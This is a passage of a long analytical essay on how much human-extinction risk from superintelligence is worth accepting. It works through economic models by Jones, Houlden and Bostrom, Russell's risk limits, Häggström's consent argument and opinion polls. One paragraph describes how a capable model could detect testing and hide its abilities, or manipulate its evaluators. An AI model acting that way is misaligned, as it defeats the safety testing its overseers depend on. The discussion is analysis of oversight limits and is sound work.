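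| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and half as many deaths | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, and half as many deaths | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

At a γ of 2, the future is worth 325 units without AI and about 342 with 10% growth, an improvement of only 5%. The gain is small because ordinary growth would eventually supply most of what money can do for people, and even immediate infinite consumption would add little more. At a γ of exactly 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that many economists prefer values above 1. A γ of 1.5 gives a threshold of about 10% for fast growth, so two economists who agree completely about AI could still disagree over whether to accept Musk's lower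 figure.

In *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), an extension of Jones's work written for effective altruists, Tom Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling as well as bring people closer to it. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago, for example, could not have bought antibiotics. If AI raised the ceiling by a quarter at a γ of 2, the threshold for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to about 24%.

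Jones was startled by his own result for logarithmic utility. "I'm not log utility at all," he told the San Francisco audience, because he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. He said he didn't need another iPhone but did need more days of life in the Bay Area. He also gave even lower thresholds for growth alone, about 2% at a γ of 2 and 0.5% at a γ of 3.

### Lives against lives

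Jones then considered medicine, since an AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year would probably also find cures for cancer and heart disease. He calculated that if it halved the death rate, even someone with a γ of 3 should accept an extinction risk of more than one in four.

He explains this by saying that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer, but a year of life gained makes up for a year of life lost, whatever the person would have died of. If deaths and discounting each reduce the value of the future by 1% a year, the whole future is worth 50 years of present life (1 ÷ 0.02). Halving the death rate lowers the total reduction to 1.5% a year and raises the future's worth to about 67 years, an improvement of a third, which justifies a 25% risk under the break-even rule. Longer life therefore accounts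 for 25 points of both the 26.5% and the 29% in the table, and higher consumption adds the remaining 1.5 and 4 points.

But Jones's figures for halving mortality depend on his assumption that people face the same chance of dying at every age, so that halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Real adults' chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving it at every age would give a 40-year-old the prospects of someone aged 32, or about eight more years of life. For a person with forty years left, that gain of a fifth would be worth an extinction risk of about 17%, or around 20% once 10% growth is added at a γ of 2. To reach Jones's figures, AI would have to slow ageing, because curing the common fatal diseases would not add enough years.

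He also tried discounting the future less. Without medical progress, this makes people more cautious, because they stand to lose more and later generations would be rich anyway. At a γ of 2, the threshold for infinite consumption drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if medical progress halves deaths, discounting less raises the threshold from about 30% to 91%.

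That last figure depends heavily on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and most of the value comes from people who would otherwise never exist. On a person-affecting view, those people are no reason to take the risk. In another example, he fixes the number of births per year, and doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%, which is still very high.

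### The executives' figures beside the table

Musk's 20% extinction risk is far above the 4.9% threshold for someone with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 who wants AI only for wealth. If AI also halves mortality, the threshold rises to 29%, and 20% is well below it. At a γ of 1.01, a 20% risk is acceptable for wealth alone. Accepting Musk's 20% therefore requires either an unusually low aversion to risk or a very large advance in medicine.

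Dario Amodei's 25% would pass with half as many deaths at a γ of 3, but by only 1.5 percentage points. The comparison is rough because his figure covers more than extinction and he does not defend the trade. Geoffrey Irving's 50% passes in the second row only for someone whose utility is close to logarithmic. AI researchers' median answer in 2023, 5%, narrowly fails at a γ of 2 if growth is the only benefit.

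Whether a double-digit extinction risk is worth taking therefore depends on what AI would do for health. Economic growth is a weaker argument for accepting such a risk, unless one assumes that, as people get richer, extra money loses its value to them much more slowly than most people's choices suggest.

### Rich people should be more careful

In Jones's model, richer people should be less willing to gamble, since their lives are already good and more money improves them less. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, and the highest annual risk worth taking for 10% growth is 10% divided by v.

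| Consumption compared with the US average | Value of a year of life, in years of one's own consumption | Highest acceptable risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 4% |
| Average | 6 | 1.7% |
| Four times | 27 | 0.4% |
| A hundred times | 699 | 0.014%, or 1 in 7,000 |

Billionaires should be the least willing to accept extinction risk from AI. Even with logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a hundred times the average should accept just over half the annual risk that an average American would. Yet several of the people running AI laboratories are extremely rich and are continuing to develop the technology.

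Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the slides for a July talk, suggests a reason beneath the one-in-three result: "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" A year earlier, in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, he said that if AI's designers are very tolerant of risk, "they may not have the average person's risk tolerance". This is plausible, because most start-ups fail and people who strongly dislike risk seldom found one. But a founder whose company fails can start another, so willingness to take that risk is a poor guide to what anyone should risk on everyone's behalf. Fame could also matter, and it is a benefit the other eight billion people would not share. In San Francisco, Jones imagined the head of a laboratory reasoning that if it all worked out,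 he would be the most famous person in history.

Jones also infers that poor countries may be more willing to gamble than rich ones. This is plausible to a degree, since an extra thousand dollars can change a poor family's life. But his formula works badly for the very poor. At a γ of 2, the value of a year of life (7 − 1/c) falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. More than half of the world's people live on less than that, and hardly any of them would agree that their lives are no better than death. The model also assumes the same growth for everyone. A farmer in Malawi who expects most of the profits to stay in California has less reason to accept the risk.

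### What the calculation leaves out

Jones's figures assume that a single planner chooses for all of humanity. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a later reworking of his equations, calls the idea that society can decide this collectively "a big if!" Jones told his San Francisco audience that everyone else would accept the larger risk too, "if we're all identical". The table of incomes shows that people are not identical, so a planner who averages their preferences will impose on many people a risk they would have refused.

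The planner also regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that counting the difference could lower his thresholds. They have a good reason to feel this way, because the survivors of a plague that killed a tenth of humanity could raise children and in time restore the population. In the model, however, every later generation would stay a tenth smaller.

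In Jones's second model, the benefits and the danger arrive together, but by 2026 he expected the benefits to be late. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes his reasons, which don't depend on any slowdown in AI itself. An economy is a chain of tasks, and improving some of them does little until people also improve the weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), slides for a Stanford reunion, Jones gave the example of infinite software. Software makes up 2% of the economy, so an unlimited supply would make Americans only 2% richer. By his own formulas, that gain is worth an extinction risk of about a third of one percent. Harm can come sooner, because breaking one link may be enough to break the chain.

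If people run the whole risk now but faster growth and longer lives begin only in twenty years, the thresholds are much lower. At a γ of 2, the threshold for growth alone drops from 4.9% to about 2.3%, and with half as many deaths it drops from 29% to about 21%. Musk's 20% would be just below that 21% threshold, and Amodei's 25% would be above it.

### Houlden adds the option of waiting

The model also does not include the option of delaying AI. Jones recognized that it might be best to delay AI for as long as delay makes it safer, but he did not calculate how long that would be. Houlden calculated it in April 2024.

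Houlden began by correcting a smaller problem in Jones's first model, where the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off. This makes using AI look better than it should, so Houlden let the economy grow by 2% a year without it. With 10% growth from AI and a 1% annual risk, a planner with close to logarithmic utility would then run the AI for 15 years instead of 37. On the same assumptions, planners with a γ of 2 or 3 would never run it.

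Next he tested a six-month pause, with AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk. He assumed the pause would let researchers reduce the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only if γ was low and either the planner discounted the future very little or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. Where it was not worthwhile, it did slight harm because it delayed growth.

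Finally, Houlden let the planner choose how long to pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years for planners with a low γ, and none for more risk-averse planners. This was strange, because people who care less about extra wealth should mind less about waiting for it. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had been finding the best choice among those close to its starting point and missing better ones further away. With the error fixed, he found that pausing was best in cases where he had originally found no pause. For example, with a γ of 2, a 2% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best pause under his equations is about fifteen years.

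Anyone who cites Houlden's first table as evidence that cautious people should oppose a pause is therefore relying on a mistake. But his model leaves out medical progress, and AI might have saved some of the people who would die during a fifteen-year wait. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) focuses on those deaths.

### Selfish actors go first

Waiting can be dangerous even for someone who cares about nothing except human survival. A safe superintelligence might protect people from engineered plagues or nuclear war, and until they have one they remain exposed. Suppose other dangers carry a risk λ (lambda) of extinction each year, and safety research reduces r, the risk from building superintelligence, by a proportion k each year. Another year's delay adds kr to the chance of success but costs λ(1 − r), because humanity may not last the year. The best moment to build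 comes when the two are equal, which gives

r = λ / (λ + k).

If λ is 0.1% and k is 10%, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 1%. The value of what comes afterwards, whether wealth or long life, doesn't affect this threshold.

A government that thinks mainly of its own survival would use a higher λ. If it saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction in a nuclear war, it would go ahead at a risk of 9%, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait. An individual might be even more reckless. A man in his late seventies has about a 4% chance of dying each year, and if he thought superintelligence would save him from old age, he would accept a 29% risk under the same formula.

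Safety research could therefore increase the danger. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk from 12% to 8%. That is still too high for humanity, but low enough that the frightened government would build its superintelligence at once. If other countries could otherwise have persuaded it to wait another decade, publishing the technique would have made everyone less safe. Such techniques are still worth looking for, but this possibility is a reason to worry about who could act on them.

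### What it would be worth paying to reduce the risk

In 2025 Jones turned from whether to take the risk to how much people should spend on reducing it. The paper his slides are based on starts with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up roughly 4% of a year's economic output to limit that risk, mostly by staying at home. He reasons that a similar sacrifice could make sense if AI is at least as dangerous.

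The value that regulators place on a life supports the same conclusion. If an American life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Removing Musk's 20% would be worth $2 million per person, or over twenty years' output. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 29% and estimates it at 20% should want AI to go ahead, but should still pay a large sum to reduce the risk.

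How much people should spend also depends on how well spending reduces the risk. Jones supposes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, that spending could at most halve this risk, and that spending a whole year's output would lower it to 0.75%. Under these fairly pessimistic assumptions about safety research, he still finds that people should spend 15.8% of output on reducing the risk every year for a decade, even if they care only about themselves. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises this to 29.5%.

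Jones had guessed most of the inputs, so he ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including extinction risks from zero to 2%. On average, the best share of output to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. A critic who thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe could accept all of Jones's reasoning and still oppose the spending, because they would see not building superintelligence as the better way to cut the risk.

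Jones told the San Francisco Fed that companies together might be spending about $1 billion a year on AI safety, and that $100 billion, about a third of one percent of American output, would be easy to justify. He suggested raising the money with a tax on the chips used to train AI, perhaps ten times their price, which would also slow development. He thought China might agree to a similar tax, with outside inspectors checking both countries, because it also wants to avoid human extinction.

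The laboratories have little reason to spend so much by themselves because, as Jones noted in his 2026 slides, they do not consider the risks they impose on everyone else. If a company has 5,000 employees and values each of their lives at $10 million, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth $500 million to them. The same cut would be worth $34 trillion to the 340 million people of the United States, at the same value per life.

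## 2025 and early 2026: the objection that nobody was asked

### Russell's roulette charge

In Charles Jones's model, a planner chooses for all of humanity, but in practice a few companies are choosing. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell said that for governments to allow private companies to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty", Courthouse News reported.

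One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death, which is close to Elon Musk's 20%. Later that month Russell told members of the European Parliament that most experts put the risk of extinction at 10 to 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. That is higher than the 5% median in the best-known survey, but the survey question did not assume that anyone builds superintelligence. The charge would still be serious at 5%, because a roulette player normally risks only his own life. Nick Bostrom rejects the comparison, arguing that people who refuse to play are dying anyway.

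### One in 100 million a year

Russell gave pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 as an expert witness in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He thought people would accept an extinction risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. His benchmark was the natural danger from asteroids. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes the Earth roughly once every 100 million years. The judge later ruled that he could not discuss extinction in front of the jury, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported.

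In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he also argues for the figure by comparison with nuclear power. He reasons that if people accept a one-in-ten-million annual chance of a meltdown, they should accept at most one in 100 million for extinction, and perhaps one in a billion. Official limits are looser than the one in ten million he starts from. *Affirmative safety* (2024) gives the American limit for damage to a reactor's core. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the British nuclear limits and the aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

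| Danger | Highest chance per year |
|---|---|
| Damage to an American reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 |
| A member of the public dying because of a British nuclear plant: "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same: "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in 1 million |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft that flew all year without landing | about 1 in 114,000 |
| Human extinction, by Russell's standard | 1 in 100 million |

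Most of humanity would survive any of the other accidents in the table, so a limit a hundred times stricter is not excessive for one that nobody would survive. The executives' figures are far above that limit. Spread evenly over ten years, Musk's 20% comes to about 2.2% a year, more than two million times Russell's limit. In the interview, Russell said that AI was 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that he said ten million at a conference in Munich. The Munich figure is a total risk of one in ten divided by an annual limit, so it is about ten times too high if the risk is spread over a decade.

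Russell's standard makes more sense as a limit on what a company may do to people who have not agreed to it. As a judgment of what AI is worth, it would be absurd. A risk of one in 100 million a year means an expected 80 deaths a year, while road accidents kill more than a million people. By the break-even rule, anyone who refused a larger one-off risk would have to think that AI could improve the future by no more than one part in 100 million. Russell does not think that, and told the US Senate in December 2023 that the economic value of general-purpose AI would be "enormous".

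There is some evidence that people draw this distinction. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which argues that society has never settled on a tolerable risk for AI, cites the engineer Chauncey Starr. In 1969 Starr estimated from accident statistics that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from equally beneficial ones that others impose on them. Psychologists later doubted that choice explained the whole gap, since people also dread many imposed risks more. If Starr's factor is right, Scott Aaronson's 2% threshold for himself would shrink to one in 50,000 for everyone else, which is still 2,000 times Russell's limit.

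### Whether anyone could meet the standard

If safety research cut a 10% risk by a tenth every year, it would take about 150 years to reach one in 100 million, and everyone now alive would be dead by then. Testing could not prove that a system had reached that level. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 million years, engineers would need about 300 million years of trouble-free operation, counting all its copies together. Aircraft makers can sell a plane without a billion hours of test flights because they know how the parts fail and can calculate how rarely a part and its backups will all fail together.

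Nobody understands large AI models in that way, and Russell says companies use this as an excuse. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarizes a January session in which he said companies reply, roughly, that they don't know how to meet any requirement on risk, so nobody may impose one. He compared them to an airline industry that breeds giant birds instead of building planes. The birds sometimes eat the passengers, and the breeders say they can't offer guarantees because they don't know how the birds work.

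Russell suspects that training enormous networks can never support the guarantees people need, and that developers may have to build AI by another method. A better method could greatly shorten the 150 years, but if none exists, his standard amounts to a permanent ban and he would have to defend it as one.

In their safety policies, the companies mostly avoid the question of how much risk is acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 7% on setting a risk tolerance. The company had described a model that could help a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction, but had not said how large a chance of such harm it would accept. Thresholds of this kind do not limit how much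 risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes rivals' models, five equally dangerous companies could each report adding almost no risk, however high the total.

### Häggström's taxi driver

Olle Häggström's August 2025 paper, the source of the objection that small risks accumulate from one release to the next, opens with a hypothetical taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of you. You decline. Häggström then asks how Sam Altman's decision to release GPT-5 differs from the driver's.

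The passengers know their risk, while nobody has a reliable figure for AI. Ignorance is a good reason for restraint if waiting would reduce it. AI also puts eight billion lives at stake instead of four, though its possible benefits are far greater than five minutes saved. Häggström thinks these differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver, but that is doubtful. A passenger with forty years left to live has about four million periods of five minutes ahead of her, so if she valued every minute equally, she should refuse any jump with a risk above one in four million. If AI could add twenty years to her life, she would stand to lose only twice what she might gain.

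Finally, the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has consulted few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking. The taxi is a poor test of how much that matters, because the jump is foolish either way. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. Waiting would lower her chance of survival by three percentage points, while jumping would lower everyone's by one. The jump is now a good bet for her, but her relatives in the taxi would be risking their lives for her benefit. They may well agree, but the driver has no right to assume it. This is closer to the position of AI developers, some of whom have respectable reasons for thinking that the gamble would save lives.

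### The Trinity test and the burden of proof

Häggström knows of one striking precedent for risking everything, the Trinity atomic test of July 1945, which is also the source of Jones's Oppenheimer question. Three physicists concluded in a report that such an explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the company said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and that the risks needed more research.

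The parallel is not exact. The physicists' report dates from 1946, so nobody who approved the test can have read its last sentence, although Hans Bethe and others had done such calculations during the war. Whether air can burn in this way is also a physics question that better calculations could settle, while a new AI model may surprise even the people who trained it. But the Manhattan Project did have a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which the AI companies lack. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had come out above about three in a million. The public had no say in that limit and did not know that anyone had set one.

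Before Häggström, Russell (2023) had asked the Senate, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, to put the burden of proof on developers, a rule he said already governs nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He gave no numerical limit and granted that "safe" was too vague a requirement. He proposed starting by banning certain acts, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers.

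Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, but Häggström doubts that these tests can show that a model is safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model that can detect that it is being tested could hide its abilities. Testers also have to run a model before they can tell whether running it is safe, and a sufficiently persuasive model might manipulate them. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a cleverer model. No catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 the day after the date on his paper, but that is little evidence about models clever enough to deceive their testers.

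AI developers who bore the burden of proof, as drug makers do, could still argue that the benefits are worth the risk. Regulators approve drugs that kill some patients when the disease would kill more, although each patient can also refuse the drug.

### Hansson's dilemma

Nobody could refuse superintelligence in that way. If one company builds it and loses control, people who never used its products would die along with its customers. Häggström therefore turns to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who in 2006 examined the consequences of applying informed consent outside medicine. If everybody affected has a veto, no large project can go ahead. Among eight billion people, somebody would almost certainly refuse, even if each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so. If people have no veto, the project exposes some of them to risk against their will. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call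 this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Vetoes would also stop opponents of AI from imposing a worldwide ban, since a ban affects everyone too, including a patient whose only hope is a drug that AI might discover. If both building and banning needed unanimous agreement, neither would be permitted, yet one of the two has to happen. Anyone who says that a ban needs no consent is treating a world without superintelligence as the default. That may be right, but it needs an argument beyond the idea of consent.

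Häggström accepts that individual consent is the wrong model and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". This would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw neither condition met. He wants such consent even if the technology works, because the technology would disrupt every part of the labour market and radically change society.

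### What could count as collective consent

People sometimes reply that nobody voted on electricity, cars or the internet. This is mostly true, and cars kill many pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. But voters had a say afterward. Legislators who saw the deaths brought in speed limits, driving tests and seat belts, and the public could have demanded more. If a technology might kill everybody, the public has to approve it beforehand.

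In other cases, people did decide in advance. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of ordinary residents to study them. The board spent months questioning scientists and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions, and the council agreed in 1977. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened.

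The Austrian vote also shows the limits of national consent. Eight years after Austrians rejected nuclear power, fallout from Chernobyl reached them because their vote did not bind other countries. A US vote to allow superintelligence could likewise authorize American companies to endanger the roughly 96% of the world's population who are not American, while a vote against it could leave Americans exposed to a Chinese project. An international treaty ratified by each country's legislature would be more legitimate, though it would still leave out people whose governments are not accountable to them.

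Voters would also need to know how much risk they were agreeing to. Someone who accepts a 2% risk has not accepted 25%, and experts' estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. It may be more sensible to ask voters to set a limit on risk than to judge a particular model. Russell suggested something similar when he told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. An independent regulator could then judge whether a company's evidence met the limit, as regulators do for nuclear reactors. Members of the US Congress took only a first step toward such a decision when they proposed bills on superintelligence in late 2026.

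Even a well-informed majority might not have the right to decide. Most constitutions prevent 51% of voters from taking the lives of the other 49%. This objection is weaker for AI risk, because those who voted in favour would face the same danger. But people who reject the gamble on behalf of future generations would not consider any vote sufficient, since the unborn cannot take part.

Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 suggestion that "technology happens because it is possible". If that is right, a public vote could not stop a technology. Human cloning has looked possible since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, yet many countries have banned it and no one is known to have produced a cloned child.

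### The people who would die waiting

A reply that is harder to answer concerns the deaths that Andreessen and Barnett count against any delay. Nobody has asked the people who would die during a ten-year pause either, and they would not be alive to vote when it ended. On this view, the companies and their critics are both risking other people's lives, and the critics have no better claim to permission.

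Most people see a moral difference between killing someone and failing to save him. A man who needs a kidney has no right to take one from a stranger, even if he will die without it and she would probably be fine. Similarly, a dying patient may hope for a cure, but he has no right to demand that eight billion others risk their lives to speed it up. The distinction is less clear when a government forbids willing researchers to look for the cure, because the government is then preventing a rescue and owes the patients a justification.

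The reply therefore refutes the claim that a pause needs no consent, but it does little to help the companies. If both choices put lives at risk, that is a reason to let the public decide between them, rather than Altman or Amodei. Until then, a pause has the advantage that most people would survive it and could vote to end it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Russell was among the first 800 or so signatories, with Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Altman and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement about extinction, did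 not sign this one.

Because the two conditions are separate, the public could refuse even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. The statement did not specify how to measure buy-in, in which countries, or how large a majority would be strong enough. Unusually, its signatories came from both the American right and left, but neither a list of signatures nor a company's list of customers is a public mandate.

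The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and people who would never accept it. The question also didn't mention any drawbacks of waiting, and few people will say they want something dangerous before it is proven safe.

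Häggström cites earlier polls as signs that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants AI development to slow down. In one of them, YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI. Sixty percent favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than human", and 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. The more popular proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, as Russell does, and would allow the technology if they could meet it.

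Gallup asked a better question that spring, because it included a trade-off. It asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. They chose the rules by 80% to 9%. Some were probably thinking of their personal data rather than extinction, so the result shows broad support for caution but not how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in the risk.

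None of these three polls asked for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, because answers about existential risk depend heavily on wording, and somebody who answers "1%" may only mean "very little". British and American answers also don't represent the world. A survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, found that nearly three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with about two in five in advanced ones. Worldwide consent might therefore be easier to get than Western polls suggest. But answering a poll is not the same as consenting, especially after only a minute's thought, and the existing answers give the companies no grounds for claiming that the public silently approves.

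### Who gains and who bears the risk

Extinction would kill the executives too, but they would get a larger share of AI's gains than most people. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States to exceed $600 billion that year. Investors expect to profit from that spending, and founders and employees with shares would be among the first to get rich, while a garment worker in Dhaka who owns no shares faces the same chance of dying.

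What people stand to gain or lose also depends on their age. A woman of 80 has perhaps ten years to lose and might gain decades if AI slowed ageing soon. Her great-grandson has eighty years to lose and could still benefit if he waited thirty years for a safer system. An election would exclude nearly all of the world's children, who number about 2.4 billion and have the most years at stake.

For ordinary harms, courts can correct some of this unfairness by making companies pay. Russell thinks liability is a powerful way to make developers careful, and points out that two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion. But an extinction would leave no courts and no one to compensate. Any payment for bearing the risk would have to come beforehand, perhaps as a stake in the companies' profits. The worker in Dhaka could reasonably ask for such a payment before she agreed.

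## 2026: Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery

Nick Bostrom thinks nobody is safe even without superintelligence, although someone who asks for payment before sharing its risk assumes that she would be. Without it, the worker in Dhaka will still die, probably within a few decades, and superintelligence might prevent that death. Bostrom developed this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 45-page working paper from February 2026 that makes the fullest case yet for running a high risk of extinction.

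The paper attracted attention largely because Bostrom wrote it. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that AI could wipe out humanity. Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own views about AI, called the paper "a bit of a shock". He noted that Bostrom still believed in the danger and had not become a successionist. Bostrom had concluded that the gains from building superintelligence soon could outweigh even a large risk of disaster.

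Bostrom reached this conclusion from a person-affecting view, counting only people alive now. He also limited himself to "mundane" considerations, ones that most educated people would not find weird, and left out topics such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation. He wrote that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

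### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

Bostrom was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly lead to doom. They want nations to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose would have no end date, though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetically engineered geniuses have worked out how to make it safe.

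Bostrom replies that one could also say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else alive will die eventually. This argument works only if eight billion deaths spread over a century are much the same loss as eight billion deaths in an afternoon. The two differ only in the years each person loses if one counts only the people now alive, but they are very different to anyone who cares whether there will be people in 2200.

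Bostrom also rejects Stuart Russell's comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player gains nothing by pulling the trigger. He prefers the comparison with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without a bypass she may live for several months, with a small but accumulating daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds she gets many more years in better health. Whether she should have it, and when, depends on her attitude to risk, how much better she would feel and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. The comparison fits an old man with a failing heart well but a healthy six-year-old badly, because she will probably live until around the end of the century.

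### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. He also supposes that if superintelligence succeeded, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

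Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the break-even rule with value measured in years of life.

The general formula allows for life getting better as well as longer. Launching is worthwhile if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

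Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is that chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. In the main example, m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400, and q₀ equals q₁. Bostrom also repeats the calculation for a superintelligence that does not affect ageing and adds only 20 years of life.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
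|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

These limits apply to the risk of extinction. Bostrom adds that an AI that escaped human control might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building such an AI could be as high as 100%. That holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living, and a hostile superintelligence might prevent that.

The 97% figure also applies to a choice few people are debating, whether to build superintelligence or never build it. Most critics of the AI companies want to build it later or more safely, and Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting this too.

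### How long to wait

His next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Each year of waiting costs the lives of those who die in it and improves everyone else's odds by less than the year before. By Bostrom's formula, people should launch once the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The table gives this threshold, followed by the best wait for several starting risks.

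| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait from 20% | From 50% | From 95% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | never launch |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years | 2 years |

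(For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years, evidently a slip, since the formula gives 31.4.)

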